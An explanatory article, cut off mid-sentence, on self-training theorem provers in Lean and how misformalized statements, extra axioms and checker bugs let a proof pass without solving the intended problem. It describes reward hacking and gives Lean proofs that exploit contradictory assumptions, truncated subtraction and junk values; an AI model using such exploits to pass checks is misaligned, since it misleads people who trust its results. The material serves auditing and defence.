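# Misformalized statements and proof-checker loopholes in self-training theorem provers

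## How a theorem prover learns from its own checked proofs

An automated theorem prover is a program that searches for proofs of mathematical statements. Many of the strongest provers today are language models that write proofs in a formal language, so that a separate program, a proof checker, can verify every step. The checker also allows the model to train on its own output without a mathematician grading the proofs. The model tries to prove many statements, the checker rejects the attempts that fail, and the model trains on the rest.

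A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but it has no access to the problem that the statement is supposed to express, and the translation may be wrong. A misformalized statement is well formed but does not say what the original problem says. The checking software can also have a loophole, which lets it accept something other than a proof of the given statement from the permitted axioms (statements accepted without proof). A training loop that keeps whatever passes will reinforce proofs of misformalized statements and outputs that exploit loopholes, along with valid proofs of the intended problems.

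### A short theorem in Lean

Most current AI provers work in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) explains Lean through a small theorem about natural numbers, 0 + n = n. Here is one way to state and prove it.

```
theorem zero_plus (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n := by
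  induction n with
  | zero => rfl
  | succ k ih => rw [← Nat.add_assoc, ih]
```

Everything before `:=` is the formal statement, a mathematical claim written in a language that a computer can check. `theorem` marks the start of the claim, and `zero_plus` is its name. `(n : Nat)` introduces an arbitrary natural number n, which in Lean can be 0. The claim, `0 + n = n`, follows the next colon. `by` opens the proof, which here consists of tactics, commands that each build part of a proof automatically.

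The theorem looks too obvious to need a proof, but Lean defines addition by recursion on the right-hand number. That makes n + 0 equal to n by definition and leaves 0 + n to be worked out. The tactic `induction` splits the task into two goals. In the `zero` case the goal is 0 + 0 = 0, and `rfl` (for reflexivity) closes it, because both sides compute to the same value. In the `succ` case (for successor) Lean displays this:

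```
k : Nat
ih : 0 + k = k
⊢ 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1
```

The lines above the sign ⊢ list what the proof may use, which is a number k and the induction hypothesis `ih`, the theorem for k. The goal comes after ⊢. The tactic `rw` rewrites the goal using equations. `Nat.add_assoc` is the library's associative law, (a + b) + c = a + (b + c), and the arrow tells `rw` to apply it from right to left, which turns 0 + (k + 1) into (0 + k) + 1. Then `ih` turns 0 + k into k. Both sides are now k + 1, so no goal remains.

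Tactics are programs and can have bugs. They output an expression that spells out every inference, and a small core program, the kernel, checks that expression step by step. Yang and colleagues point out that in Lean a statement is a type and a proof is an expression, so checking a proof means checking that the expression has the right type. A faulty tactic can waste time, but the kernel should reject any invalid proof it produces. This is why *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025) describes correctness in Lean as depending on one small code base that people can audit.

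Lean also compiles a statement without a proof if the keyword `sorry` stands in for the proof, but it issues a warning. Provers typically get their tasks in this form and must replace `sorry` with a proof.

### Expert iteration

The basic training loop is expert iteration, in which the prover samples proof attempts, trains on the ones the checker accepts, and repeats. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that most later work on Lean resembles.

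1. Collect a set of formal statements. They do not need proofs.
2. With the current model $\theta_k$, make a number of attempts $a(s)$ at each statement $s$.
3. Run the acceptance filter on every attempt and keep the successes, $S_k$. The acceptance filter is everything that decides whether a proof enters the training data: the kernel, the software around it, and any added rules, such as a ban on `sorry`.
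4. Pool the successes of all rounds so far with the human-written proofs, remove duplicates, and train on the result to get the next model, $\theta_{k+1}$.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new model.

Each round should let the model prove slightly harder statements, and those proofs become training examples for the next round. In the 2022 version, every round restarts from the same base model $\theta_0$, so only the accumulated proofs carry over. Removing duplicates across rounds helped keep the process stable.

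Expert iteration trains the part of the model that writes proofs to imitate accepted proofs, without using failed attempts. Reinforcement learning in the narrower sense gives every attempt a numerical reward, such as 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward attempts more likely and low-reward ones less likely.

### GPT-f and the 2022 curriculum

At OpenAI, Polu and Sutskever (2020) brought the approach to language models. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* describes GPT-f, a model they trained to prove theorems in Metamath. Metamath is an older formal system with substitution as its only rule of inference and a library of about 38,000 proofs. For each open goal, the model proposed 32 candidate steps, a verifier discarded the invalid ones, and the search continued from the goals ranked highest by the model's own probabilities.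 They then had the model search for proofs of the theorems in its training set and retrained it on what it found, a process they compared to expert iteration.

In their ablation, two rounds of training the larger model to imitate its own proofs raised the share of validation theorems it proved only from 42.56% to 43.15%. The share reached 47.21% when the model also learned to predict which goals were provable, using both goals that its searches had resolved and goals they had not. With a bigger search budget, the final system proved 56.22% of held-out test theorems, compared with 21.16% for the best earlier system.

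Polu and Sutskever wrote their own Metamath kernel in Python for speed, and made it export proofs in the official format so that an external kernel could check them again. Before they offered 23 shortened proofs to the Metamath library, they verified that none relied on additional axioms.

In their 2022 paper, Polu and colleagues moved the method to Lean and considered which statements to train on. A program learning chess can play against itself and always have an opponent of its own strength, but a prover has a fixed set of statements and learns nothing if they are all too hard. Polu and colleagues proposed supplying statements of varied difficulty, without proofs, so that the prover could learn by proving the easier ones and work up to the harder ones.

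The first test of expert iteration used 5,600 synthetic inequalities, 800 at each of seven levels of composition. At the hardest level, repeated sampling without retraining proved none, while expert iteration proved six of the 800, a tiny fraction, even though it started with no example proofs at that level.

Eight rounds of self-training on about 25,000 theorems from mathlib, Lean's main library, raised the success rate on held-out library theorems from 56.3% to 62.6% with one attempt per theorem. By the ninth model, over 90% of the training data consisted of earlier models' outputs selected by the acceptance filter.

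For competition problems, the team wrote 327 formal statements by hand, mostly from two problem-solving textbooks, and added them to the statements the loop tried to prove. The loop proved 100 of them. On the test half of miniF2F, a benchmark of formalized competition problems, the success rate with 64 attempts rose modestly, from 33.6% before the iterations to 36.6% after. The full run took the equivalent of about 2,000 days of computing on a single A100 processor. The work's more lasting contribution was the suggestion that self-improvement in formal mathematics might reduce to generating enough good statements. Polu and colleagues named machine translation from informal to formal mathematics as one way to do this.

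### Training in 2025 and 2026

Later provers have kept this loop but changed the parts around it. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system of the same name from Harmonic, a mathematical AI company. The system produced machine-verified solutions to five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal-level score. A separate solver handles plane geometry outside Lean. For all other problems, Aristotle uses a language model trained in the style of expert iteration. The model proposes Lean tactics, a tree search similar to those in AlphaProof and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 assembles them into proofs, and the model trains on the proofs that pass Lean's check. It also learns from goals that the search disproved or failed to prove after a serious effort.

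Besides checking each proof with the kernel, the Harmonic team's acceptance filter measures how trivial the proof is and drops the trivial ones. Where the dataset contains an informal proof, a judge model predicts whether the formal proof is faithful to it, and the filter removes those judged unfaithful. Harmonic also runs the training loop in deployment. If the system cannot solve a problem, it retrains on the traces of its failed attempts at that problem and its lemmas, then tries again.

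Other groups have switched to direct reinforcement learning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company Kuaishou, used the Lean compiler's outcome as the reward. A successor to that work, *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025), lets the model see the compiler's error messages and correct itself within an attempt, and adds a minor reward for correct formatting to the reward for compiling. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) extends the reward from whole proofs to single tactics, so the model can still learn from the sound steps in a failed proof. The best-known system of this type is AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues trained with Lean as its environment (*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

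Whether the prover learns by imitation or from reward matters less for exploitation than it might seem, because both methods distinguish good attempts from bad ones only by whether they pass the filter.

### Why the loop runs out of human-written statements

A prover learns from a statement only while the statement is difficult for it but within reach. If a model proves a statement with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one accepted proof in eight attempts is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. This is about 66% for p = 1/8 but under 1% for p = 1/1,000, where the attempts mostly waste computing time. A statement that the model proves every time adds almost nothing new. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* therefore trains only on statements with pass rates between 1/8 and 1/2. As a model improves, its pass rates on some statements rise above this range, and someone has to find harder statements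 to replace them.

People have not written nearly enough formal mathematics to train a theorem prover. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems, written by more than 700 contributors since 2017. Most are general lemmas that mathematicians build on. Few resemble competition exercises, so Polu and colleagues had to write their own. Mathematics in ordinary language is much more plentiful. The NuminaMath team, whose model won a competition prize in 2024, assembled 860,000 problems with solutions when mathlib held about 161,000 theorems.

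The obvious remedy is autoformalization, in which a model translates ordinary mathematical text into formal statements. Harmonic adopted it because its collection of problems was too large to formalize by hand. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* translated its problems with Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B, a publicly available model. Autoformalization also covers proofs, where progress in 2026 has been surprisingly fast. Hales, whose formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing took about 20 years of human work, calls autoformalization "a practical reality" and cites the 13 million lines of Lean that Anthropic's system generated for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

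But the translator's errors enter the training set, and at this scale nobody reads the output. If a translator handled a million problems and got 95% of them right, for example, the training set would contain 50,000 wrong statements, about 150 times the number of statements that Polu and colleagues wrote by hand. The kernel would check proofs of those 50,000 as strictly as any others.

### What an accepted proof certifies

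If the filter accepts a proof P of a formal statement S, then P establishes S from the axioms P uses, provided that the checking software is correct. To conclude that the prover has solved the original problem, we also have to assume that S states the problem correctly and that those axioms are acceptable.

- The software worked as intended, so S really does follow from the axioms that P uses.
- Those axioms are all permitted ones, so S is a theorem in the ordinary sense.
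- S says what the problem says, so a proof of S is a proof of what somebody wanted to know.

If all of these hold, the problem is solved. So if a filter accepts a proof but the problem is not solved, there is a fault in at least one of the software, the axioms, and the statement.

The statement is the part that no proof checker can vouch for. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, stress that a translation which compiles, with no `sorry` and no extra axioms, may still have changed the meaning of the text. The 2022 curriculum paper contains a neat and apparently unnoticed example. One of the problems in its hand-written set goes like this: let f(x) = Ax + B and g(x) = Bx + A, where A ≠ B. If f(g(x)) − g(f(x)) = B − A, what is A + B? The answer is 0, and the formal statement asks for a proof of that. But its second assumption reads

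```
∀ x, f x = b * x + a
```

with f where g should be (∀ means "for all"). The first assumption already says that f(x) = ax + b. At x = 0 the two give f(0) = b and f(0) = a, so a = b, and a further assumption says a ≠ b. The assumptions contradict each other and any conclusion follows from them. Logicians call such a statement vacuous. One could replace the 0 by 17 and prove that too.

The model found a proof by contraposition that supplies the value x = 0, where the assumptions contradict each other. The contradiction uses neither g nor the condition that makes the problem non-trivial. Polu and colleagues print the proof among their examples and praise it for chaining several non-trivial steps of reasoning. There is no sign that the model was looking for a flaw. It didn't need to, because search finds whatever proof is within reach, and this one was short. Since the statement was in the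 training curriculum, any accepted proof of it goes into the training data under the loop's rules.

Milder mismatches are easier to catch. Polu and colleagues warn that one of the two olympiad problems their models solved is much weaker in its formal version. Contestants had to find conditions on two constants, whereas the formal statement supplies the conditions and requires only a proof that they are necessary. A formal statement can also be false. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but doesn't exclude 0, which is a natural number in Lean, so a = b = c = 0 refutes it. A false statement has no correct proof, so the prover only wastes its attempts.

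A statement also includes every definition it relies on. Xena reports that the company Axiom Math's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on around 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and that its author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

Any Lean file can declare a new axiom, and a file that declares a contradiction as an axiom can prove every statement. The kernel accepts these proofs because each conclusion follows from the axioms. The placeholder `sorry` similarly relies on an axiom, `sorryAx`, from which Lean can derive anything. The Harmonic team therefore counts a problem outside geometry as solved only if the Lean proof has no gaps and uses no axioms like `sorryAx`.

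Which axioms to permit is partly a choice. Rute and GasStationManager (2025), in a discussion on the Lean community's chat server, considered trusting only the kernel and the standard axioms. GasStationManager thought this might be enough for now, but pointed out that some users will want `native_decide`, a tactic that settles a claim by running compiled code. Anyone who allows it must also trust the compiler.

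A training loop depends on more software than Lean's small kernel. The experiments in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) take their reward from Kimina Lean Server, which keeps a pool of Lean processes running and compiles proof attempts in parallel. Because the reward is whatever the server reports, a mistake in how it handles an unusual compiler message would affect training even if the kernel had no bugs.

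The kernel can have bugs too. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes one that let a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, pass the official kernel in July 2026. Lean's developers fixed it within an hour of the formal report. Lean has since gained several more kernels, one with a computer-checked proof that it is consistent. The announcement, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), still calls that kernel "not bulletproof" because the compiler and runtime underneath it may have bugs.

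### A reward that cannot be hacked?

A model is reward hacking when it earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how the reward is computed, without doing the intended task. Much of the enthusiasm for formal proof comes from the hope that a proof checker prevents this. Published claims to that effect vary a good deal in strength.

Yang and colleagues argue that a formal environment can "guarantee the soundness of reasoning" and permits evaluation "without worrying about hallucination". For the steps from a formal statement to its proof, this is close to the conditional guarantee above. It does not cover the translation of the problem into a formal statement, which they treat as a separate research area. The Harmonic team modestly calls verification in Lean "a reliable and fast reward signal". The team also included a judge for faithfulness in Aristotle's training loop, which suggests that they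 did not consider a compiled proof sufficient.

Commentators have gone further. Latent Space, a newsletter on AI engineering, wrote in a piece on Axiom Math that checking proofs in Lean is "obviously a much stronger reward signal" than statistical guesses about quality. The introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Mathematical Superintelligence*, a podcast episode with Harmonic's founders, describes Aristotle's performance as "in principle limited only by the scale of compute" available for reinforcement learning, but also says the episode will discuss the assumptions behind a Lean verification. The notes to TWIML AI's *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), written by the host rather than by Szegedy, a leading researcher on autoformalization, contrast informal reasoning, "prone to errors and subversion", with the "provably correct reasoning"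 of formal systems.

Ken Ono, a number theorist who joined Axiom Math, told Physics Today that he wants the company's software to give "absolute" confidence. He also said he was not advocating removing humans from the adjudication process.

People who work on the tools tend to be warier. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that much of the discussion "incorrectly presumes formal = slopless". Jason Rute, a researcher on machine learning for theorem proving, wrote in December 2025 that there is "no clear notion of 'correctness' in Lean", above all in adversarial situations, where the author of a proof may be trying to trick the checker. Rute (2025) also saw no clear guidance on how to use Lean to verify a contentious theorem, which seems the more practical complaint. Lean was built for mathematicians who wanted their proofs to be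 right, whereas a model in training is under pressure to produce proofs that the checker accepts.

In the 2026 post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, two specialists who sign as Max and Thomas acknowledge Lean's appeal for reinforcement learning as "a fully verifiable endeavor." They bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-generated proof will fool experts within a year. The proof must pass Comparator, a tool that checks a submission against a trusted copy of the statement, and then survive at least 48 hours of scrutiny from experienced Lean programmers. It can do so through either a subtle misstatement or a bug in Lean.

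Max and Thomas both expect models to cheat. Max, who has a background in security, thinks some cheats will get past human reviewers. Thomas, who writes and reviews code that extends Lean, is betting that the community's tools for inspecting proofs will expose a hack quickly, because hacks tend to be brittle and to look odd from some angle. He concedes that his analysis says little about attacks that exploit errors in the trusted statement itself.

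## How formal statements come to say the wrong thing

Most catalogues of translation errors sort them by cause. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of research problems stated in Lean, distinguishes slips in Lean's syntax, misunderstandings of its types and operators, misrepresentations such as a wrong quantifier or a dropped hypothesis, and mistakes already in the source. A prover in training, however, typically receives the formal statement and the filter's response to each attempt, but not the source. The effect of a wrong statement on training therefore depends on whether it has a proof and what that proof looks like.

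| Effect of the error | Is there a proof? | What the loop does |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous | Yes, because the assumptions contradict each other | Keeps any proof that finds the contradiction |
| Trivially true | Yes, for a reason that has nothing to do with the problem | Keeps a very short proof |
| False | No, because there is a counterexample | Spends its attempts and keeps nothing |
| Provable but different | Yes, and it may be real mathematics | Keeps a correct proof of the wrong theorem |

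Vacuous and trivially true statements probably do the most harm to the training data, because their proofs teach the model little besides how to find flaws in statements. When the formal statement is a different theorem, the model can still learn something from proving it. For example, if a problem asks for a maximum but the formal statement requires only an upper bound, the model still learns something about proving bounds. The mismatch mainly misleads anyone who counts the original problem as solved, as with Erdős problem 124, where an AI system proved a weaker version than Erdős intended.

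It is hard to measure how much search is wasted on false statements, because a prover's repeated failure could mean that a statement is false or just hard to prove. *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (2024) reports spending over 20,000 CPU-days on Lean-Workbook-Plus, a large set of machine-translated problems, to prove or disprove 17% of it. The remaining 83% is an unknown mixture of hard and false statements. A system like Aristotle, which also learns from goals it disproves, can make some use of the false ones. But if a filter accepts a proof of a false statement, it has a checker loophole or permits a bad axiom.

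Selecting statements by pass rate removes only some of the flawed ones. Leanabell-Prover-V2 keeps statements that the model proves between 1/8 and 1/2 of the time. This rule would drop a statement whose flaw the model exploited on every attempt, but it would keep one whose flaw the model exploited on one attempt in four, and training would then make the model better at exploiting it.

### Contradictory and missing assumptions

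The mistyped f made the 2022 curriculum problem vacuous, but contradictions can also come from a sensible-looking translation. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) discusses an olympiad problem about an infinite periodic word with minimal period N. An early version of CombiBench, a benchmark of combinatorics problems, expressed "minimal" by assuming that no number smaller than N is a period. But 0 is smaller than N, and shifting a word by 0 places never changes it, so 0 always counts as a period, which contradicts the assumption. Here is a simplified version with an absurd conclusion.

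```
theorem minimal_period (W : ℤ → Fin 2) (N : ℕ) (hN : 0 < N)
    (hmin : ∀ M : ℕ, M < N → ¬ Function.Periodic W M) : 1 = 2 := by
  exfalso
  apply hmin 0 hN
  simp [Function.Periodic]
```

`exfalso` replaces the goal with a contradiction, and the next two lines derive one. Ammanamanchi and colleagues show a model's proof of the full problem that works the same way. Adding the requirement 0 < M fixes the statement.

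Leaving out "positive" can have the same result. One problem in FormalMATH, a benchmark of 5,560 problems, concerns a sequence where, for every positive n, the sum of $a_d$ over all divisors d of n is $2^n$. The task is to show that n divides $a_n$, which requires a nontrivial proof. The formal version doesn't exclude n = 0.

```
theorem divides_term (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) : ∀ n, n ∣ a n := by
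  have h := ha 0
  simp at h
```

Ammanamanchi and colleagues list this simply as a failure to rule out 0, but it also makes the assumption contradictory. Mathlib gives 0 an empty set of divisors, so the sum at n = 0 is 0, while $2^0$ is 1. The assumption therefore contains the claim 0 = 1, which is all the proof needs.

A missing condition can also make the goal trivial. One exercise is to prove that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. (A Sylow p-subgroup is a largest subgroup whose size is a power of p.) The Lean version doesn't require p to be prime or to divide 312, so it can be proved by taking p = 1, since the subgroup then contains only the identity and is therefore normal.

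At other times a missing assumption makes no difference, though even specialists can misjudge its effect. An exercise in Axler's linear algebra textbook assumes that a vector space V is finite-dimensional, but its formal version in ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, omits this assumption. Ammanamanchi and colleagues use it as their main example of a missing hypothesis and write that the theorem needs it, but the theorem holds without it. The exercise asks for a subspace that meets the null space of a linear map only in 0 and has the same image as the whole space. Any complement of the null space works, and with the axiom of choice, which mathlib uses freely, every subspace of every vector space has a complement. The formal statement is therefore true and more general than the exercise.

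Machine translators tend to lose assumptions that a textbook states far from where it uses them. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes an AI agent that omitted a side condition printed at the end of a long definition when translating it. While proving a later theorem, the agent failed repeatedly on the cases generated by the affected rule, and could not determine whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong.

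### Arithmetic that differs from arithmetic on paper

In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. Suppose we want to state that a² + b² − 2ab is never negative. On paper, this holds because the expression equals (a − b)². If a and b are declared as natural numbers in Lean, the statement is trivially true because no natural number is negative.

```
theorem sum_of_squares (a b : ℕ) : a^2 + b^2 - 2*a*b ≥ 0 := by
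  exact Nat.zero_le _
```

The lemma `Nat.zero_le` says that every natural number is at least 0. The prover has learned nothing about squares.

The same convention can make a true claim false. Another FormalMATH problem compares the set M of numbers a² + 1 with the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, for positive whole numbers a and b. In ordinary arithmetic, M is {2, 5, 10, …} and N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, so M is a proper subset of N, and this is the inclusion formalized. But with truncated subtraction, b = 1, 2 and 3 all give 0 + 5 = 5, so N becomes {5, 10, 17, …}. It no longer contains 2, which is in M, so N is a proper subset of M instead.

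Truncated subtraction is often harmless. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) gives the example of a statement about n² − 1 for odd n. An odd natural number is at least 1, so the subtraction is never truncated.

Division by zero gives 0. A standard exercise asks for a proof that no real numbers x and y satisfy 1/x + 1/y = 1/(x + y). Clearing denominators gives x² + xy + y² = 0, which forces x = y = 0, and then the original fractions make no sense. A literal translation is

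```
theorem no_such_pair : ¬ ∃ x y : ℝ, 1/x + 1/y = 1/(x + y)
```

which is false in Lean, because x = 0 and y = 1 give 0 + 1 = 1. The statement needs the assumptions that x, y and x + y are not zero. If the translator had instead turned the question "is there such a pair?" into a claim that there is one, the same numbers would have proved it.

Whole-number division is a subtler trap. When Lean sees `1/2` as an exponent with no indication that it is a real number, it reads it as division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 0. So `x^(1/2)` is x⁰, which is 1. Take the claim that √(xy) ≤ 1 whenever x and y are non-negative and add up to 2:

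```
theorem sqrt_bound (x y : ℝ) (hx : 0 ≤ x) (hy : 0 ≤ y)
    (h : x + y = 2) : (x * y)^(1/2) ≤ 1 := by
  norm_num
```

`norm_num`, a tactic for numerical calculation, reduces the goal to 1 ≤ 1 without using any of the assumptions. The general inequality √(xy) ≤ (x + y)/2, written with the same exponent, becomes 1 ≤ (x + y)/2, which fails at x = y = 0. The same error therefore rewards the prover for a trivial proof of the first statement and makes it search for a nonexistent proof of the second. Another benchmark problem asks for the smallest whole number n with 1/2 < n/9. The answer is 5, but when division rounds down, the condition becomes 0 < n/9, which first holds at n = 9.

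Writing the exponent as `(1/2 : ℝ)` repairs `sqrt_bound`, but a statement can have a correctly written real exponent and still be unprovable. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found such a problem about the cube root of a real number r. Mathlib defines real powers to be compatible with complex roots, so it gives (−8)^(1/3) the value 1, where a school textbook would give −2. Ospanov and colleagues formally proved that the statement is false for a negative r.

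### Wrong connectives and answers given away

"There is an even prime greater than 2" is false, but if a translator writes an implication arrow where "and" belongs, the resulting formal statement can still be proved.

```
theorem even_prime : ∃ p : ℕ, (2 < p ∧ Even p) → p.Prime :=
  ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

An implication is true whenever its first part is false. The number 0 is not greater than 2, so it satisfies the implication and the theorem holds. The intended statement has `∧ p.Prime` in place of the arrow. The error is easy to make because the arrow that is wrong in a "there exists" statement is correct in a "for all" statement ("for every p, if p is an even number greater than 2, then …").

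Some machine translations have even less content. *Lean-GAP* (2026), which covers graduate algebra problems, lists statements that compile but amount to "there exists an x such that True". The failures varied by model. Goedel and GPT-5 produced mostly empty existence claims like this, whereas DeepSeek-R1 tended to make the whole conclusion `True`.

Missing brackets can change what a formal statement means. One miniF2F problem bounds the product of the factors 1 + 1/2^k for k from 1 to n. Without brackets around the factor, Lean applies the product sign only to the 1 and leaves 1/2^k outside, which made the statement unprovable, according to Ospanov and colleagues. The k outside the product is undeclared, but by default Lean can turn an undeclared letter into a new variable instead of reporting an error. Ammanamanchi and colleagues advise dataset authors to switch this feature off.

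Giving away the answer is different, because here the formal statement may be entirely true and sensible. A competition problem asks for the largest value of AMC + AM + MC + CA, where A, M and C are non-negative whole numbers that add up to 12. The miniF2F version reads

```
theorem amc12_2000_p12 (a m c : ℕ) (h₀ : a + m + c = 12) :
    a*m*c + a*m + m*c + a*c ≤ 112
```

This statement gives the prover the number 112 and leaves out the word "largest". If the translator had written 200, the statement would still be provable. To express that 112 is the maximum, the translator must add that some choice of A, M and C reaches it.

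Withholding the answer from the formal statement also causes a problem. Ospanov and colleagues restated a 1997 olympiad problem, which asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers with $x^{y^2} = y^x$, so that the prover must define the solution set and then prove it correct. But Lean lets the prover define the set as "all pairs that satisfy the equation", which makes the theorem true by definition, so someone has to add a rule about what counts as an answer. For multiple-choice problems, their version avoids this by listing the options in the formal statement.

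### Why 1/0 = 0 does not break the logic

Lean has to define 1/0 because a function in Lean must return a value for every input of its type, and division takes any two real numbers, including 0. Mathlib sets 1/0 to 0, and users call such an arbitrary choice a junk value. *A Formalization of the Generalized Quantum Stein's Lemma in Lean* (2025) lists others, such as 0 for the derivative of a function that isn't differentiable.

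The same paper reports that division in earlier versions of Lean required a proof that the denominator was not zero. This ruled out division by zero but made rewriting tedious. If every fraction a/b carries a proof about b, then replacing b with an equal expression leaves a proof that is still about the original b, and the user has to repair it each time. Another option is to change the logic so that terms can be undefined. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, objects that a logic with a third truth value for "undefined" would mean giving up classical logic for little benefit.

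Junk values cannot produce a contradiction, because they are only a definition. Anyone can define a function on paper that equals a/b when b is not zero and 0 when it is. The argument that dividing by zero leads to absurdity sets c = 1/0, multiplies both sides by 0 and gets 0 = 1. It relies on the rule (a/b) · b = a, which mathlib has only for b ≠ 0. Other rules, such as (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c, also hold when c = 0 under the convention, so mathlib states them without a condition. A participant in *Division and Mod by 0*, a discussion on the forum of the proof assistant Rocq, points out that a conventional proof divides only where division is allowed, and there the extended function agrees with the ordinary one.

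An operation's junk values can change the meaning of a statement only if the statement uses that operation, directly or through a definition. A proof may therefore use junk values freely. The paper on Stein's lemma takes Fermat's Last Theorem as its example. The theorem's statement uses addition, powers and inequality but not division, so a checked proof establishes the ordinary theorem even if the proof divides by zero.

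### Errors in hand-written statements

miniF2F, the benchmark on which Polu and colleagues measured their curriculum, contains 488 competition problems that people formalized by hand. Ospanov and colleagues had Lean experts check all of them. About 40% of the formal statements contained an error, and the team changed over 300. Most of the errors made problems easier: 88 statements were simplified and another 81 "excessively simplified", with a goal far from the original. Only 16 were unprovable. In terms of training effects, a loop would have rewarded the great majority of these errors.

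The team released two corrected versions. In the milder one, the wording and the formal statement match, but the statement may still contain the answer. The stricter one follows the original competitions. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, given 32 attempts per problem, proved 73.4% of the original test half, 68.1% of the milder version and 64.4% of the stricter one. The first drop is about 13 of the 244 test problems. Nearly all of it comes from the prover losing 17 problems that had been simplified and gaining 5 that had been impossible. Goedel-V2, the strongest prover tested, fell from 82.0% to 74.2% on the milder version and 72.5% on the stricter one, but the same three groups account for only 2 of the roughly 19 problems it lost in the first step. Other rewording, or chance, must explain the rest.

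Ospanov and colleagues also tested a full pipeline, in which the Kimina autoformalizer translates a problem from words into Lean and a prover then tries to prove the result. With Goedel-V2 as the prover, Lean accepted a proof for 77.5% of the original test problems. This fell to 49.2% when the team gave no credit for proofs of excessively simplified versions. On the milder corrected version of the benchmark, the two figures were 74.2% and 69.7%. So for over a quarter of the original problems, the accepted proof was of a version much easier than the competition problem.

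What counts as an error is partly a judgement, and the 40% depends on a strict one. One problem from the American competition AIME asks for the positive number x that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{t-29}+\frac{1}{t-45}=\frac{2}{t-69},$$

where t stands for x² − 10x.

The original formal statement assumed that the three denominators are not zero. Ospanov and colleagues deleted these assumptions on the grounds that contestants were not given them. But writing such a fraction on paper already assumes a non-zero denominator, so the original was arguably more faithful. The new version is still true, because none of the three values of t that make a denominator zero satisfies the equation under Lean's convention. The prover now has to check these values, which the contest problem did not require.

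The corrections also contain mistakes. For the stricter version of a multiple-choice problem about logarithms, the team printed a formal statement with the options 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32, but the competition's options included 0, 1 and log₂ 5.

ProofNet also contains many faulty statements. Poiroux (2024), in *ProofNet fix*, a thread on the Lean chat server, estimated that the formal statement differed in meaning from the informal one in over 25% of its 371 pairs. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) later reported 118 faulty entries, or 32%. That audit combined a human reading of every statement with automatic searches for counterexamples and contradictions. It also included running a prover on the benchmark and reading the proofs to see whether they exploited flaws that the human readers had missed. The whole procedure was repeated three times.

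Both benchmarks are several years old, but more recent and careful work also contains errors. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) presents 50 research theorems that were formalized by hand and reviewed. Audits with Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra then found formalization mistakes for 11 of the 50 papers, which were fixed before release. For another 7, the mistake was in the published paper, which omitted a usually trivial assumption that the theorem needs to be true. The same source counts 511 merged corrections of misformalized statements in the Formal Conjectures repository, which held 3,604 statements in October 2026. A correction may cover several statements or revisit an old one, so the ratio of these numbers is not an error rate.

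### Errors in machine-translated statements

*Lean Workbook* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used training set of machine-translated problems. A model translated about 328,000 problems from posts on a competition mathematics forum. Of the translations, 205,079 compiled, and 57,231 also passed an automatic comparison with the original wording. The team reports that 93.5% of the final set is correct.

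That figure comes from a small sample. The team checked 95 statements, ten from each of the three most common topics and five from each of thirteen others, and found 85 correct (89.5%). Weighting by topic raises the accuracy to 93.5%, but most of the weight falls on the 30 statements from the three most common topics. Two of those 30 were wrong, which is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from just under 80% to about 98%.

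Ying and colleagues report that their translator wrote cube roots as `(a*b*c)^(1/3)`, which equals 1 in Lean. After they added corrected examples to its training data, it still got such cases right only about half the time. It did no better on maxima, which it often translated as one-sided bounds.

When Ying (2024) announced the dataset on the Lean chat server, Bolton Bailey picked ten statements at random and compared them with the originals. He scored 6 to 8 of them as correct, depending on how generously one judges. One lacked its variables and conditions. Another replaced a maximum with an upper bound, a third dropped half of the problem, and a fourth had 5/2 · (ab + bc + ca) where the original has 5/(2(ab + bc + ca)). Another looked as if it would not compile because of stray line-break characters. A sample of ten is too small to refute the 93.5% figure, but the result shows that the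 score depends heavily on who checks the statements and how strictly.

Another exchange in that thread shows how easily a reader can miss an error. Adam Kurkiewicz asked about an inequality for x, y and z whose formal version had an extra assumption, xyz = 1:

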